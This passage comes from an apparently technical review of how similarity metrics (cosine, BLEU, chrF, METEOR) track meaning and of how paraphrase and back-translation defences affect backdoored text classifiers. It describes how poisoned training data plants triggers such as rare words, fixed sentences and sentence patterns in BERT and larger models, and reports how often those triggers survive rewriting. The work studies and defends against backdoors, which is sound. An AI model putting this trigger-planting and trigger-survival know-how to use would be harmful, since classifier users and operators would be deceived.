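The gain on simple negations was modest. The encoders' average accuracy at choosing the paraphrase over the negation rose from 77.25% to 81.93%, while the correlation with human ratings fell by about one point. Even the best encoder still scored the negation higher in more than a tenth of cases. The gain was much larger on a harder test that combines negations with antonyms and has three candidate answers. Two hundred training examples raised average accuracy from 59.22% to 73.74%, and a thousand raised it to 75.18%. The accuracy of all-mpnet-base-v2 rose from 32.1%, no better than guessing, to 45.66%.

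A defender could plausibly collect two hundred examples. But weights chosen to detect negation may not help detect wrong-sense synonyms, which are the more common error in synonym replacement and which Cao didn't test.

Truong, Verspoor and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations*, retrained all-mpnet-base-v2. They had GPT-3.5 write four kinds of negation and two kinds of hedge for each of about 31,000 sentences, then trained the encoder to keep the hedged versions close to the original and push the negated ones away from it. Before training, "Global warming is real" had a cosine similarity of 0.81 with "Global warming is a hoax" and only 0.78 with "There is no doubt that global warming is real". Afterwards the scores were 0.39 and 0.85.

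The retrained encoder also did better on NevIR, a search test in which two queries differ by a negation and each has its own correct document. An encoder passes only if it ranks the documents correctly for both queries, which guessing achieves 25% of the time. The original encoder scored 8.10%, probably because an encoder that ignores the negation ranks the same document first for both queries. Retraining raised the score to 40.56%, but lowered the score on ordinary search tasks from 43.10 to 35.75 and the average over 56 general datasets from 58.79 to 57.14.

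For someone who only wants to check rewritten texts, the loss on search tasks matters little, but the treatment of hedges might matter more. Truong and colleagues trained the encoder to place "I will probably go to school" close to "I will go to school", which is reasonable when the alternative is a denial. But if a classifier has to separate firm promises from vague ones, a rewrite that adds "probably" changes the true label, and this encoder was trained to score the two versions as similar.

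## BLEU against human judgement, for swapped words and back-translated text

BLEU needs no encoder, so it avoids the differences between encoders that make cosine scores hard to interpret. But it only counts shared wording, and its agreement with human judgement depends heavily on what people use it for.

### What changes when the original is the reference

BLEU still works well for its original purpose of scoring translation systems against human translations over a whole collection of texts. Freitag, Grangier and Caswell (2020), in *BLEU might be Guilty but References are not Innocent*, ranked 22 systems that had translated the same news sentences from English into German, once by BLEU and once by human ratings, and found a rank correlation of 0.88. They point out that the systems varied widely in quality, and any measure that separates the best from the worst will do well on such a set.

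The correlation rose to 0.91 when linguists reworded the reference translations as much as they could, although raters judged the reworded references slightly less accurate. BLEU scores were much lower with these references. The ranking of the systems was therefore informative, but the size of the scores depended a good deal on how the reference was phrased.

Someone evaluating a rewriting defence often has only one program's average score. The reference also plays a different role. A human translator works independently of the translation system, so phrases they share are some evidence that the system got the meaning right. A rewritten text is made from its own reference, so the phrases they share are mostly ones the program left unchanged.

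### Altered French sentences

Michel, Li and colleagues (2019) tested BLEU in this second role in *On Evaluation of Adversarial Perturbations for Sequence-to-Sequence Models*. They were studying attacks that change a few words of a sentence to make a translation program fail, and wanted an automatic score that matched human judgements of whether the meaning had survived.

BLEU was compared with two alternatives, METEOR and chrF. METEOR matches words between two sentences, accepting shared stems, synonyms and listed paraphrases as well as exact matches, and scores the overlap. chrF scores the overlap of short character sequences, so a slightly altered word still gets partial credit.

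The test used 900 pairs of French sentences, each an original and its altered version. In 300 pairs, the attack could replace a word with any other. In another 300, it could use only the ten words with the nearest embeddings in the translation program. In the last 300, it misspelled words, usually by swapping neighbouring letters. Each group had equal numbers of sentences with one, two and three changed words.

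Two people rated each pair from 0 (completely different meaning, or one sentence is meaningless) to 5 (essentially the same meaning, and both sentences are well formed). A rating of 3 meant that the key information matched but details differed. When the two raters disagreed, a third decided. The table shows how strongly each score correlated with the ratings.

| Altered sentences | BLEU | METEOR | chrF |
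|---|---|---|---|
| All 900 pairs | 0.415 | 0.440 | 0.586 |
| One changed word | 0.351 | 0.352 | 0.486 |
| Two changed words | 0.403 | 0.424 | 0.588 |
| Three changed words | 0.334 | 0.393 | 0.560 |
| Any replacement word | 0.274 | 0.572 | 0.599 |
| Nearest-neighbour word | 0.534 | 0.584 | 0.606 |
| Misspelling | 0.274 | 0.319 | 0.383 |

Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in ratings that a score accounts for. Across all 900 pairs, that share is about 17% for BLEU and 34% for chrF, so even the best of the three scores leaves most of the variation unexplained.

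When only one word is swapped, BLEU depends almost entirely on the length of the sentence and the position of the word, so the correlation of 0.351 can't reflect how good the replacement was. It probably arises because one odd word harms a long sentence less than a short one, and BLEU also falls less for long sentences.

### Why counting characters helped

An example from Michel and colleagues shows what chrF adds. The original sentence is "Pourquoi faire cela ?" ("Why do this?"), and each type of attack changed only the first word. The scores below come from applying the BLEU and chrF formulas by hand. BLEU is calculated with sacrebleu's default smoothing because the altered sentences share no four-token sequence with the original.

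| First word becomes | Meaning of the new word | BLEU | chrF |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Puorquoi" | a misspelling of "why" | 59.5 | 83.2 |
| "interrogez" | "interrogate" | 59.5 | 49.3 |
| "construisant" | "building" | 59.5 | 49.0 |

A French reader would easily understand the first version and struggle with the other two. chrF separates them because the misspelled word still shares most of its letter sequences with the original. Michel and colleagues give this as one reason chrF led on the French sentences, a third of which contained misspellings. They also note that METEOR has better synonym information for English than for French. When they compared English translations with human references, METEOR reached 0.478, close to chrF's 0.497, while BLEU reached only 0.357. BLEU was designed to compare translations with human references, but here it scored one sentence at a time, and its result is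 far below the 0.88 it reached when ranking whole systems.

chrF's advantage nearly disappears in the nearest-neighbour group, which is the closest to synonym replacement. Its lead over METEOR, 0.606 against 0.584, was not statistically significant. Spelling is also a poor guide to whether a synonym is good, since "begin" and "start" share almost no letter sequences, while "illegal" contains all of "legal". A defender who chose synonyms by chrF would favour other forms of the same word, much as strict cosine thresholds do.

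Michel and colleagues also report that 90% of the French pairs rated 4 or 5 had a chrF above 78. A threshold of 78 would therefore reject few good pairs, but this figure doesn't measure how many bad pairs it would accept. It would probably accept many, because against one of their French-to-English programs, sentences with three unrestricted replacements averaged 74 and those with three nearest-neighbour replacements averaged 78.

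### Higher scores for worse sentences

BLEU can also rank two sentences in the wrong order. In *Beyond BLEU*, Wieting, Berg-Kirkpatrick and colleagues (2019) trained one translation system to maximize BLEU and another to maximize a score based on the cosine similarity of sentence embeddings, then compared the two systems' translations from German. The cosines below are multiplied by 100.

| Human translation | System's translation | BLEU | Cosine |
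|---|---|---|---|
| "All that stuff sure does take a toll." | "None of this takes a toll." | 25.98 | 54.52 |
| | "All of this is certain to take its toll." | 18.85 | 77.20 |
| "Workers have begun to clean up in Röszke." | "Workers are beginning to clean up workers." | 29.15 | 69.12 |
| | "In Röszke, workers are beginning to clean up." | 25.97 | 95.39 |

In the first case, the translation that contradicts the reference gets the higher BLEU score. In the second, the translation that loses the name of the town does. Harmless changes can also lower BLEU severely. Where the human translation had "I don't know how to explain - it's really unique", a version that expanded only "it's" scored 78.25. Another that also expanded "don't" and added an "it" after "explain" scored 39.13.

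Wieting and colleagues found these examples by searching for translations on which BLEU and their own measure disagreed most, so the examples don't show how often such disagreements occur. The gap is smaller in their broader comparison. On five years of test sets with human ratings of sentence similarity, BLEU's correlations (multiplied by 100) ranged from 37.8 to 67.4, and their encoder's ranged from 60.7 to 80.1. On two sets of translation-quality ratings, the encoder led BLEU by only about three to five points, and METEOR beat both. Wieting and colleagues suspect this is because quality ratings take fluency into account, which their encoder largely misses.

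More recently, Ouf, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Reverse Engineering User Stories from Code using Large Language Models*, needed a way to compare "user stories", short statements of what someone wants from a piece of software and why. They prepared 60 pairs, 20 for each of three known kinds of relationship, and reported the average scores for each group. They also tried BERTScore, which compares texts using BERT's vectors for individual words.

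| Pairs | BLEU | BERTScore (plain BERT) |
|---|---|---|
| Same meaning, minor changes in wording | 90 | 97 |
| Same meaning, about half the wording changed | 65 | 85 |
| Different meaning | 56 | 60 |

The average BLEU score drops 25 points when the wording changes and the meaning doesn't, but only another 9 when the meaning changes too. Ouf and colleagues conclude that BLEU can't distinguish texts that differ only in wording from texts that also differ in meaning. The format probably contributes, because user stories typically follow the pattern "As a …, I want … so that …", which gives even unrelated stories some wording in common. The averages were the same with and without smoothing, which suggests that nearly every pair shared at least one four-word sequence. Comments don't follow such a template, but they may share stock phrases. The test is small and doesn't report the spread within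 each group, so it can't show how often a threshold would misclassify a pair.

### Back-translated news and persuasion labels

The altered French sentences had at most three changed words. Back-translation can change much more, and the amount depends on the intermediate language. *NAP at SemEval-2023 Task 3* (Falk, Eichel and Piccirilli, 2023) describes an entry in a competition to detect 23 persuasion techniques in news articles. The team had little training data, so they made more by back-translating the labelled passages with MarianMT, the set of translation models also used in the Saarland toxicity study. BLEU scores for their English passages varied widely.

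| Intermediate language | BLEU, single words only | BLEU, sequences of up to four words |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 80.37 | 60.63 |
| Italian | 73.45 | 52.31 |
| German | 73.13 | 51.39 |
| French | 68.01 | 47.23 |
| Russian | 54.83 | 28.76 |

A defender who switched only the intermediate language, from Spanish to Russian, would halve the BLEU score. The lowest score was 11.19, for French passages translated into Polish and back. Their single-word score was only 20.98, so roughly four out of five words did not match. Ordinary rewording seldom changes that many words, so the cause may be faulty or truncated translations.

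Falk and colleagues describe most of these scores as reasonable and take the higher ones as a hint that the paraphrases are good. They also recognize that BLEU doesn't show whether a persuasion technique survives, so for each of five languages they had one native or near-native speaker read the back-translations of ten passages. The readers scored fluency, faithfulness to the original and variety of wording from 1 to 5, and judged whether the original label still applied. A member of the team finished the German ratings.

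Average fluency was about 4 and faithfulness between 3 and 4. Whether a label survived did not follow BLEU. Loaded Language, the label for emotionally charged wording, mostly survived in German but not in English or French, even though English had the highest average BLEU (48.06, against 33.34 for German and 32.80 for French). This could happen if the label depends on one or two charged words, which a back-translation can replace and still score well.

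The evidence is weak, however, because the readers also missed labels in unaltered passages. In a companion exercise on translated text, Falk and colleagues included six original passages per language as a check. The German reader judged Loaded Language absent in over 70% of the cases officially labelled as containing it, and the English reader never found Slogans. The readers may therefore have missed some of the labels that seemed to disappear in back-translation even if the text had not been altered. A larger study would need to use several readers per passage and count only the labels they recognize in the original.

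Adding the back-translated passages to the training data improved the team's classifiers on all 23 techniques. This is some indirect evidence that many labels survived, since the improvement would be unlikely if most of the copied labels were wrong. But training can tolerate some wrong labels among thousands of examples, whereas a defence bases each user's answer on a single rewritten text, so a lost label usually means a wrong answer.

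### BLEU as a penalty for copying

Researchers who build paraphrasing systems, by contrast, want a low BLEU score against the original. Lin and Wan (2021), in *Pushing Paraphrase Away from Original Sentence*, call this score "self-BLEU" and try to lower it. Their system paraphrases its own output repeatedly, with a safeguard to keep the meaning from drifting.

Sun and Zhou (2012), in *Joint Learning of a Dual SMT System for Paraphrase Generation*, introduced iBLEU, which sets this penalty against a reward for matching reference paraphrases:

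iBLEU = α × BLEU(c, r) − (1 − α) × BLEU(c, s)

c is the paraphrase, s is the source sentence, and r stands for reference paraphrases written by people. The weight α controls the penalty for copying s, which is zero at α = 1 and grows as α falls.

Sun and Zhou's paraphraser used back-translation, from English to Chinese and back. They tuned it with different values of α, then had two people judge the meaning of 100 paraphrases from each version, giving 200 judgements for each.

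| α | BLEU against references | BLEU against source | Meaning changed | Almost the same | Same |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.75 | 53.51 | 33 | 53 | 114 |
| 0.9 | 28.28 | 48.08 | 31 | 77 | 92 |
| 0.8 | 27.39 | 35.64 | 31 | 78 | 91 |
| 0.7 | 23.27 | 26.30 | 35 | 105 | 60 |

BLEU against the source fell by half from the first row to the last, while the number of paraphrases with a changed meaning stayed almost the same. The number judged to have exactly the same meaning dropped from 114 to 60, with most of the difference going to "almost the same". BLEU therefore tracked the loss of nuance that people noticed, but not the serious errors. A toxicity classifier usually still works when some nuance is lost. This pattern has a limit, since Sun and Zhou found that the sentences became incomprehensible when α fell below 0.6.

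iBLEU doesn't suit a defence directly, because nobody has written reference paraphrases for the comments that users submit. *SMCLM* uses a version that needs only the source. With S for the cosine similarity between the source and the paraphrase, and B for their BLEU on a scale from 0 to 1, the formula comes to

score = 3 / (2/S + 1/(1 − B))

This is a weighted harmonic mean of S and 1 − B, with S counting double. An exact copy scores 0, however high its cosine. The Saarland study's averages for back-translation, a cosine of 0.8492 and a BLEU of 43.79, give about 0.73. With the same cosine and a BLEU of 80, the result would be 0.41. This comparison is approximate, because *SMCLM* counts sequences of up to three words and scores each sentence separately. A paper that offers BLEU as evidence of preserved meaning would rank the two the other way and report the BLEU of 80 as the better result.

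Neither reading agrees well with people's overall opinion of a paraphrase. *On the Evaluation Metrics for Paraphrase Generation* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2022) compared automatic scores with human ratings of English and Chinese paraphrases. BLEU against the input correlated at −0.113 with the English ratings and 0.109 with the Chinese ones. The penalized version, iBLEU, did little better, at 0.013 and 0.155. METEOR reached 0.469 on the English set.

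The ratings covered both faithfulness and originality, which affect BLEU in opposite ways, so Shen and colleagues tried to separate them. They first selected pairs of paraphrases that were about equally far from the input in wording but differed clearly in meaning according to a sentence encoder. If BLEU measured meaning, the paraphrase with the higher BLEU should have had the better rating. The correlation between the difference in BLEU and the difference in rating was only 0.067 in English and 0.372 in Chinese. For BERTScore, it was 0.785 in English and 0.576 in Chinese. Selecting the pairs with an encoder may favour measures like BERTScore, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap in English.

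They then selected pairs of paraphrases with similar meanings but different amounts of rewording. People preferred the more reworded paraphrase, up to a point. When at least one of the two was within a normalized edit distance of 0.35 from the input, the correlation between distance and rating was 0.635 in English and 0.655 in Chinese. When both were further away, it was about 0.02 in both languages. Shen and colleagues therefore propose a score whose copying penalty disappears at a distance of 0.35, so rewording beyond that doesn't raise the score. A defender might want a different cut-off, since a paraphrase that satisfies a reader may still contain the trigger.

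### Interpreting a back-translation BLEU of 43.79

BLEU gives a fair idea of how many words survived the round trip. Suppose each word survives independently with probability q. Then a sequence of n words survives with probability qⁿ, and if the length doesn't change, the geometric mean of the four precisions is

BLEU ≈ 100 × (q × q² × q³ × q⁴)^(1/4) = 100 × q^2.5

A BLEU of 43.79 gives a q of about 0.72. Falk and colleagues' English passages provide a check on the formula, because their single-word score estimates q directly. Across their five intermediate languages, the formula overestimates q by 1.5 to 6.1 points, probably because back-translation tends to change neighbouring words together. A more realistic estimate for the toxicity study is therefore 66% to 70% of words surviving.

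If three trigger words each had a 66% to 70% chance of surviving back-translation, all three would survive in 29% to 34% of comments, by the same calculation as for the other rewriting methods. The attack success rate after back-translation was 43.43%, which corresponds to about a 76% chance of survival per trigger word. Ordinary classifier errors may explain part of the difference, but the result also fits the suspicion that plain nouns such as "weekend" usually come back from German unchanged.

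Comparing BLEU scores across papers is risky. Falk and colleagues' passages scored 51.39 when back-translated through German with the same family of translation models, so 43.79 is not unusual, and internet comments may be harder to translate than news. *SMCLM* reports 81 to 88 for back-translation, but this may not mean that its method changes the text less, because its score stops at three-word sequences, ignores capital letters and punctuation, and compares each source sentence with a set of five back-translations made through five languages.

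The score is much less informative about meaning. The closest guide is Sun and Zhou's experiment, in which two versions scored 48.08 and 35.64 against the source, on either side of 43.79. For both versions, people judged that the meaning had changed in 31 of 200 cases (15.5%). Those translation programs date from 2012, and a current one would probably make fewer serious errors, possibly with the same BLEU score.

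## Rewriting defences and the labels that follow

A defender rewrites a text so that a classifier will label it correctly. Similarity scores are only an indirect check on that label. A few studies have checked it more directly by measuring how back-translation and other rewriting changed a classifier's output, and one of them worked out how much of the damage was not caused by the trigger.

### What a rewriting defence is for

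McDermott, Yang and Mao (2023), in *Robustifying Language Models with Test-Time Adaptation*, state the aim as a formula. Let F be the classifier, X the original text, X_adv the attacked version that arrives, and X_def the defender's rewrite. S is a similarity score from 0 to 1, and ε is a similarity threshold. The defender wants

F(X_def) = F(X) ≠ F(X_adv)  and  S(X_def, X_adv) ≥ ε

So the rewrite should get the label that the original would have had, and it should stay similar to the text that came in.

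The similarity condition compares the rewrite with the attacked text because the defender never sees the original. If the attacker has changed the meaning, a rewrite that stays close to the attacked text preserves the change. Suppose the attacked text has a cosine of 0.8 with the original, and the rewrite has a cosine of 0.8 with the attacked text. Each angle is 36.9°, so the original and the rewrite could be 73.7° apart, a cosine of 0.28.

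The label condition also has a gap, because F(X) may be wrong. McDermott and colleagues avoid this by attacking only texts that the classifier labels correctly. Gupta, Blum and colleagues (2023), in *Don't Retrain, Just Rewrite*, replace F(X) with the true label. They trained Google's T5 to turn altered texts back into the originals and leave clean texts unchanged. Their stated aim is to remove the alteration "instead of just preserving the meaning".

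Meeting the similarity condition doesn't guarantee the right label. A program that returns every text unchanged scores a perfect 1, but the classifier's errors remain. *IMBERT* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2023) includes an attacked film review that reads "a solid examination of the bb male midlife mn crisis mb", where the three nonsense words are triggers. Translation into Chinese and back removed only the word "the". The result has a BLEU of 74.3 against the attacked text, and the classifier still gave it the attacker's label.

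A rewrite can also get the right label without being similar to the original. If a program replaces a 200-word complaint about a restaurant with "Terrible service", a classifier of positive and negative reviews will almost certainly label the rewrite correctly, even though BLEU would be near zero and most of the complaint's content would be lost.

A rewrite can restore the correct label without restoring the meaning, as an example from McDermott and colleagues shows. Their rewrite of a news item about Irish football brought back the label "Sports". But the manager, Brian Kerr, was still called "Daren", as in the attacked text, and players who had "pulled out" of the squad were now "kicked out" of it.

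### The same cosine, very different labels

McDermott and colleagues also report cosine similarity alongside label results, which few studies of defences do. Their program hides each word in turn, uses BERT to predict it, and replaces up to three of the words that are hardest to predict. They tested it on 1,000 successful attacks for each combination of attack and dataset, and on clean texts that the classifier had labelled correctly.

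| Texts | Average cosine with the incoming text | Correct label after rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| News, clean | 0.948 | 98.2% |
| News, TextFooler | 0.938 | 79.0% |
| News, PWWS | 0.936 | 68.8% |
| Yelp reviews, clean | 0.950 | 98.7% |
| Yelp reviews, TextFooler | 0.958 | 75.6% |
| Yelp reviews, PWWS | 0.952 | 65.7% |

All six average cosines are within 0.022 of each other, while the share of wrong labels ranges from 1.3% to 34.3%. The attacked Yelp reviews had higher cosines than the attacked news items but got the right label less often. Length probably explains the higher cosines, since the reviews average 179 words and the news items 53, and the program changed at most three words in either.

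How wrong the classifier was before rewriting is a much better predictor of whether rewriting will reverse an attack. On news items that TextFooler had altered, the classifier's average loss, a measure of how far its output is from the correct answer, was 1.28 for the attacks that rewriting reversed and 2.24 for those it didn't. Rewriting mostly corrected the classification of texts that the attack had only just pushed into the wrong class.

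McDermott and colleagues say they computed cosine similarity between each rewrite and the attacked sentence. The high scores therefore can't show that the rewrites are closer to the clean originals, although the researchers take them as a sign of this.

### What back-translation did to labels

Gupta and Krishna (2023), in *Adversarial Clean Label Backdoor Attacks and Defenses on Text Classification Systems*, tested back-translation against an attack that leaves every training label correct, so checking the labels does not reveal it. The attacker adds the nonsense word "cf" only to training examples that already belong to the class they want the classifier to predict, and the classifier learns to associate "cf" with that class.

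The experiments used BERT classifiers for two tasks. One classifies sentences from film reviews as positive or negative (SST-2). The other decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither (MNLI). Back-translation went through French. One version back-translated only the texts to be classified, and the other also back-translated the training data and trained a new classifier on it.

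| Defence | Film reviews, accuracy | Film reviews, attack success | MNLI, accuracy | MNLI, attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.3 | 100 | 84.3 | 100 |
| Back-translation of test texts | 85.8 | 42.2 | 79.2 | 22.5 |
| Back-translation of test and training texts | 87.4 | 35.2 | 82.1 | 13.4 |
| Half of the tokens replaced with BERT's guesses | 82.2 | 55.4 | 58.8 | 54.3 |

Back-translation clearly beats random replacement, but it lowered accuracy on the film reviews by 9.5 points, compared with a drop of 2.56 points in the Saarland toxicity study. By the same bounds as before, between 9.5% and 18.9% of the clean sentences changed label.

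Some of that loss may come from unfamiliar phrasing, and training the classifier on back-translated text should recover most of that part. This training recovered only 1.6 of the 9.5 points lost on the film reviews and 2.9 of the 5.1 points lost on MNLI. The rest looks more like lost meaning, though some back-translated training examples may also have had labels that no longer fitted them.

The remaining attack success rate is also hard to interpret. With back-translated test texts, the classifier mislabelled 14.2% of clean film sentences. If its errors fell evenly on both classes, it would label about 14% of negative sentences positive without any trigger, which is about a third of the 42.2% that count as successful attacks. Separating these errors from the real successes requires a classifier that never learned the trigger.

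How the attacker planted the trigger made little difference. When Gupta and Krishna used mislabelled training examples instead, the attack success rate on the film reviews was 42.0% after they back-translated the test texts. They report no similarity scores, but they say the method is limited by its need for a "faithful" paraphraser.

### Which triggers survive the round trip

The effect of back-translation depends heavily on the type of trigger. *Triggerless Backdoor Attack for NLP Tasks with Clean Labels* (Gan, Li and colleagues, 2021) tests back-translation through German against four attacks on BERT. The figures are averages over three datasets: film reviews, offensive tweets and news topics.

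| Trigger | Attack success before | Attack success after |
|---|---|---|
| Rare nonsense word | 100 | 49.9 |
| Combination of swapped synonyms | 98.0 | 74.1 |
| None | 96.6 | 88.0 |
| Sentence pattern | 99.1 | 91.6 |

The combination attack trains a program to choose synonyms that together act as the trigger. Back-translation weakened it about three times as much as it weakened the sentence-pattern attack. Gan and colleagues suggest that translation breaks up the combination, which fits the earlier calculation for triggers that need several words at once. Back-translation weakened the rare-word attack even more, so combinations aren't the most fragile kind of trigger.

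In the attack with no trigger, the attacker picks one test sentence and adds correctly labelled training examples that BERT represents in nearly the same way but that belong to another class. The trained classifier then puts the chosen sentence in that class. Back-translation has no trigger to remove here, and Gan and colleagues suspect that the reworded sentence stays too close to the original in BERT's representation for the classifier to change its label. If so, the wrong label persists because the rewording preserves the meaning.

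Results for rare words also vary between studies. He and colleagues back-translated film reviews through Chinese with Google Translate and found that 84.0% of rare-word attacks still worked. They inserted one, three or five nonsense words into each text, and one surviving word is probably enough. If each word independently had a 60% chance of surviving, at least one would survive in 60%, 93.6% and 99.0% of these texts respectively, an average of 84.2%. The high success rate may therefore not mean that individual words survive unusually often.

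Better translation doesn't necessarily make a better defence. *Semantic Consensus Decoding* (2026), a study of tampered models that write chip-design code, notes that GPT-5 may keep trigger words when it translates or paraphrases a request. Keeping an unfamiliar word is often reasonable, since it might be a name. Paraphrasing was the best of the older defences on one benchmark but still left an average attack success rate of 23.93%.

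### Large language models as classifiers

Most of these results concern BERT. In *Invisible Textual Backdoor Attacks based on Dual-Trigger*, Hou, Yue and colleagues (2024) planted backdoors in three much larger models they had trained to classify film reviews: Qwen2 (72 billion parameters), Llama 3 (8 billion) and Llama 3.2 (3 billion). They then back-translated the texts through Chinese. Each cell shows the attack success rate before and after back-translation.

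| Trigger | Qwen2 72B | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The word "bb" | 100 → 56.7 | 99.95 → 54.4 | 100 → 56.6 |
| The sentence "no cross, no crown" | 100 → 79.1 | 100 → 75.7 | 100 → 75.0 |
| Sentence pattern | 93.6 → 64.3 | 83.6 → 49.6 | 82.1 → 49.6 |
| Sentence pattern with the subjunctive | 99.7 → 91.7 | 99.2 → 73.0 | 99.8 → 79.0 |

After back-translation, the 72-billion-parameter classifier was at least as vulnerable as the smaller ones, and much more vulnerable to the two attacks that use sentence patterns. For "bb", the results are close to the 60% survival rate estimated from He and colleagues' experiment.

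Clean accuracy fell by 2.4 to 3.6 points under the first three attacks and by 4.5 to 8.5 points under the last. Untampered versions of the same models lost 3.3, 1.7 and 0.5 points. So at least for Llama 3.2, most of the lost accuracy depended on the tampering, and rewriting alone did little harm.

### Testing the attacked texts on an untampered classifier

He and colleagues also trained BERT on clean data, took test texts from outside the attacker's chosen class, attacked them in three ways, and scored the classifier's predictions against the true labels. This classifier had never seen a trigger, so the trigger had no special effect on it.

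| Test texts | Film reviews | Offensive tweets | News topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 93.7 | 68.3 | 93.3 |
| Nonsense words inserted | 90.8 | 65.8 | 92.8 |
| Fixed sentence inserted | 93.7 | 60.4 | 91.1 |
| Reworded to fit a sentence pattern | 82.2 | 43.3 | 78.2 |

Inserting words or a sentence usually did little harm, but rewording text to fit a sentence pattern lowered accuracy by 11.5, 25.0 and 15.1 points. The attack's paraphrasing program forces each text to begin with a subordinate clause, sometimes with bizarre results. A tweet saying "I don't know why he is still in his job" became a garbled sentence ending "we do n't know why he 's still." A long warning to family and friends was reduced to "* do not".

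He and colleagues conclude that the paraphraser had damaged the meaning, probably because it had not been trained on these kinds of text. Some of the attack's apparent success therefore came from this damage rather than from the trigger. That share can be calculated from their figures for the two tasks with only two classes, where every error counts as a success for the attacker.

| Texts reworded to a pattern that get the attacker's label | Film reviews | Offensive tweets |
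|---|---|---|
| Tampered classifier, no defence | 95.5% | 99.6% |
| Tampered classifier, after back-translation | 79.5% | 87.5% |
| Untampered classifier, no defence | 17.8% | 56.7% |

An untampered classifier would have given the attacker's label to 56.7% of the attacked tweets, so a defence that disabled the trigger perfectly but left the damage to the text would still appear to fail on them. The damage may not explain all of these failures, because the untampered classifier already mislabelled 31.7% of the clean tweets in this group.

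Hou and colleagues' similarity scores support the conclusion. They used all-MiniLM-L6-v2 to compare original texts with versions reworded by the same kind of paraphraser. The average cosine similarity was 0.168 for film reviews, 0.076 for tweets and 0.049 for news items, close to the level of unrelated texts. For texts with a nonsense word inserted, it was between 0.93 and 0.96. Cosine similarity could detect the paraphraser's damage because the damage was severe.

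It did much worse with Hou and colleagues' own attack, which combines the sentence pattern with the subjunctive. A language model rewords the text, and the average cosine for film reviews is 0.877. But in one of their examples, the original review praises a film whose "spirit of iconoclastic abandon" makes it giddy viewing, while the reworded version begins "If only it had the spirit of iconoclastic abandon" and so complains that the film lacks that spirit. Hou and colleagues present this as a case where the core meaning survives.

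An untampered classifier could easily miss that reversal as well, since the sentence still contains the same cheerful words. It can also mislabel a text because of clumsy grammar that a person would understand. Sometimes the label counted as an error is correct. For example, "* do not" is not an offensive tweet, even if the original was. The test therefore measures how many wrong labels the trigger didn't cause, but a person has to read the texts to find out what caused them.

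*Rethink the Evaluation for Attack Strength of Backdoor Attacks* (2022) had already compared attack success on clean-trained and tampered classifiers, and found that the usual figures greatly overestimate the success of attacks that change a text's style.

The same comparison can separate harm done by a defender's rewriting from harm that depends on the classifier. In Gan and colleagues' study, back-translation lowered the average accuracy of untampered classifiers on clean texts from 90.0% to 89.8%. It lowered the accuracy of classifiers tampered with by the sentence-pattern attack from 89.2% to 80.6%. Both groups were tested on the same clean texts, so a loss of meaning can hardly explain the larger drop.

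### Paraphrase, summary and a vote

More recent defences rewrite the text with a large language model. Jiang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Reformulation is All You Need*, asked GPT-4o to produce three versions of each text: a paraphrase in a neutral style, a summary and a back-translation. The classifier labels all three, and the defence takes the majority label. With more than two classes, all three labels can differ, in which case it takes the summary's label.

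They tried this on BERT for film reviews and on RoBERTa for news topics.

| Task and trigger | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after | Attack success before | Attack success after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, rare word | 91.0 | 92.4 | 100 | 12.3 |
| Film reviews, inserted sentence | 91.3 | 94.6 | 100 | 13.7 |
| Film reviews, poetic style | 88.8 | 92.4 | 78.7 | 23.5 |
| Film reviews, sentence pattern | 86.6 | 88.5 | 87.4 | 43.7 |
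| News, rare word | 92.8 | 87.7 | 98.9 | 9.4 |
| News, inserted sentence | 93.1 | 88.8 | 100 | 2.2 |
| News, poetic style | 91.0 | 85.6 | 92.1 | 50.2 |
| News, sentence pattern | 93.1 | 88.8 | 100 | 3.3 |

These results are much better than those of back-translation alone in the older studies. The vote also helped untampered classifiers handle texts altered to fool them. TextFooler cut BERT's accuracy on film reviews from 91.7% to 4.7%, and the vote brought it back to 79.1%. On the news items, accuracy fell from 94.6% to 17.3% and recovered to 86.3%.

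Jiang and colleagues stress that the vote sometimes improved accuracy on clean texts, for example from 91.70% to 92.06% on film reviews. The percentages in their tables all match whole numbers out of 277, so each test sample apparently contained 277 texts. The film review gain is therefore one more correct text, 255 instead of 254, and could have come from as few as one changed label or as many as 45. The losses on news items, 12 to 15 texts in the four tampered classifiers, are more convincing than the smallest gains.

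Their comparison with Gupta and colleagues' rewriter may also be unfair. Jiang and colleagues report 24.2% accuracy for that rewriter on film reviews attacked by TextFooler. Gupta and colleagues measured 24.0%, but their attacker could keep querying the defended system until something worked. Jiang and colleagues describe rewriting texts attacked beforehand, which is a much easier test for a defence. If the 24.2% comes from the harder test, most of the gap between it and 79.1% could be due to the difference in method.

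Of the three kinds of rewriting, summaries were best at undoing attacks that alter words, though not always best for clean texts. They also keep the least of the original wording. A summary half as long as its source can't score above 36.8 on BLEU, because the brevity penalty alone is e^(1 − 2), or 0.368. Choosing among the three by BLEU against the original would therefore probably rule out summaries, despite their success against these attacks.

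Summaries may work partly because GPT-4o has, in effect, already classified the text. A summary such as "The film is dull" nearly states the label, which leaves BERT little to work out. This is fine for the defender, but it means good results with GPT-4o may not carry over to a weaker rewriter. Jiang and colleagues trained small GPT-2 models to imitate GPT-4o. On the clean news items, accuracy fell by 5.8 points with the GPT-2 models and by 2.2 points with GPT-4o.

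A vote helps most when the three rewrites fail on different texts. If each gives a wrong label 20% of the time, independently, the majority is wrong 10.4% of the time. But if the attacker's paraphraser has already destroyed a text's meaning, all three rewrites start from the same damaged text and will tend to fail together. The 43.7% and 50.2% that remain in the table could be due to surviving triggers, damaged texts or both. We can't tell which, because Jiang and colleagues didn't run the attacked texts through an untampered classifier.

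They also report no cosine similarity or BLEU scores for the rewritten texts, although they instruct GPT-4o to preserve the original meaning and say that the method does so. *PEPPER* (2025), a study of tampered image generators, describes the same trade-off between similarity and protection that the Saarland results suggested.

### A protocol for reporting label flips

None of these studies reports everything needed to judge what rewriting did to the labels, but together they contain nearly all the parts.

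The first step in evaluating a rewriting defence is to record each clean text's true label and its predicted label before and after rewriting. These records give the number of predictions in each true class that went from right to wrong, from wrong to right, and from one wrong label to another. McDermott and colleagues report a similar measure, the share of correctly labelled clean texts that stayed correct, but they leave out texts that the classifier had got wrong, so their figures don't include predictions that rewriting corrected. Attacked texts need the same counts, because a single attack success rate may not distinguish a text that got its correct label back from one that, where there are more than two classes, moved to a third label that is also wrong.

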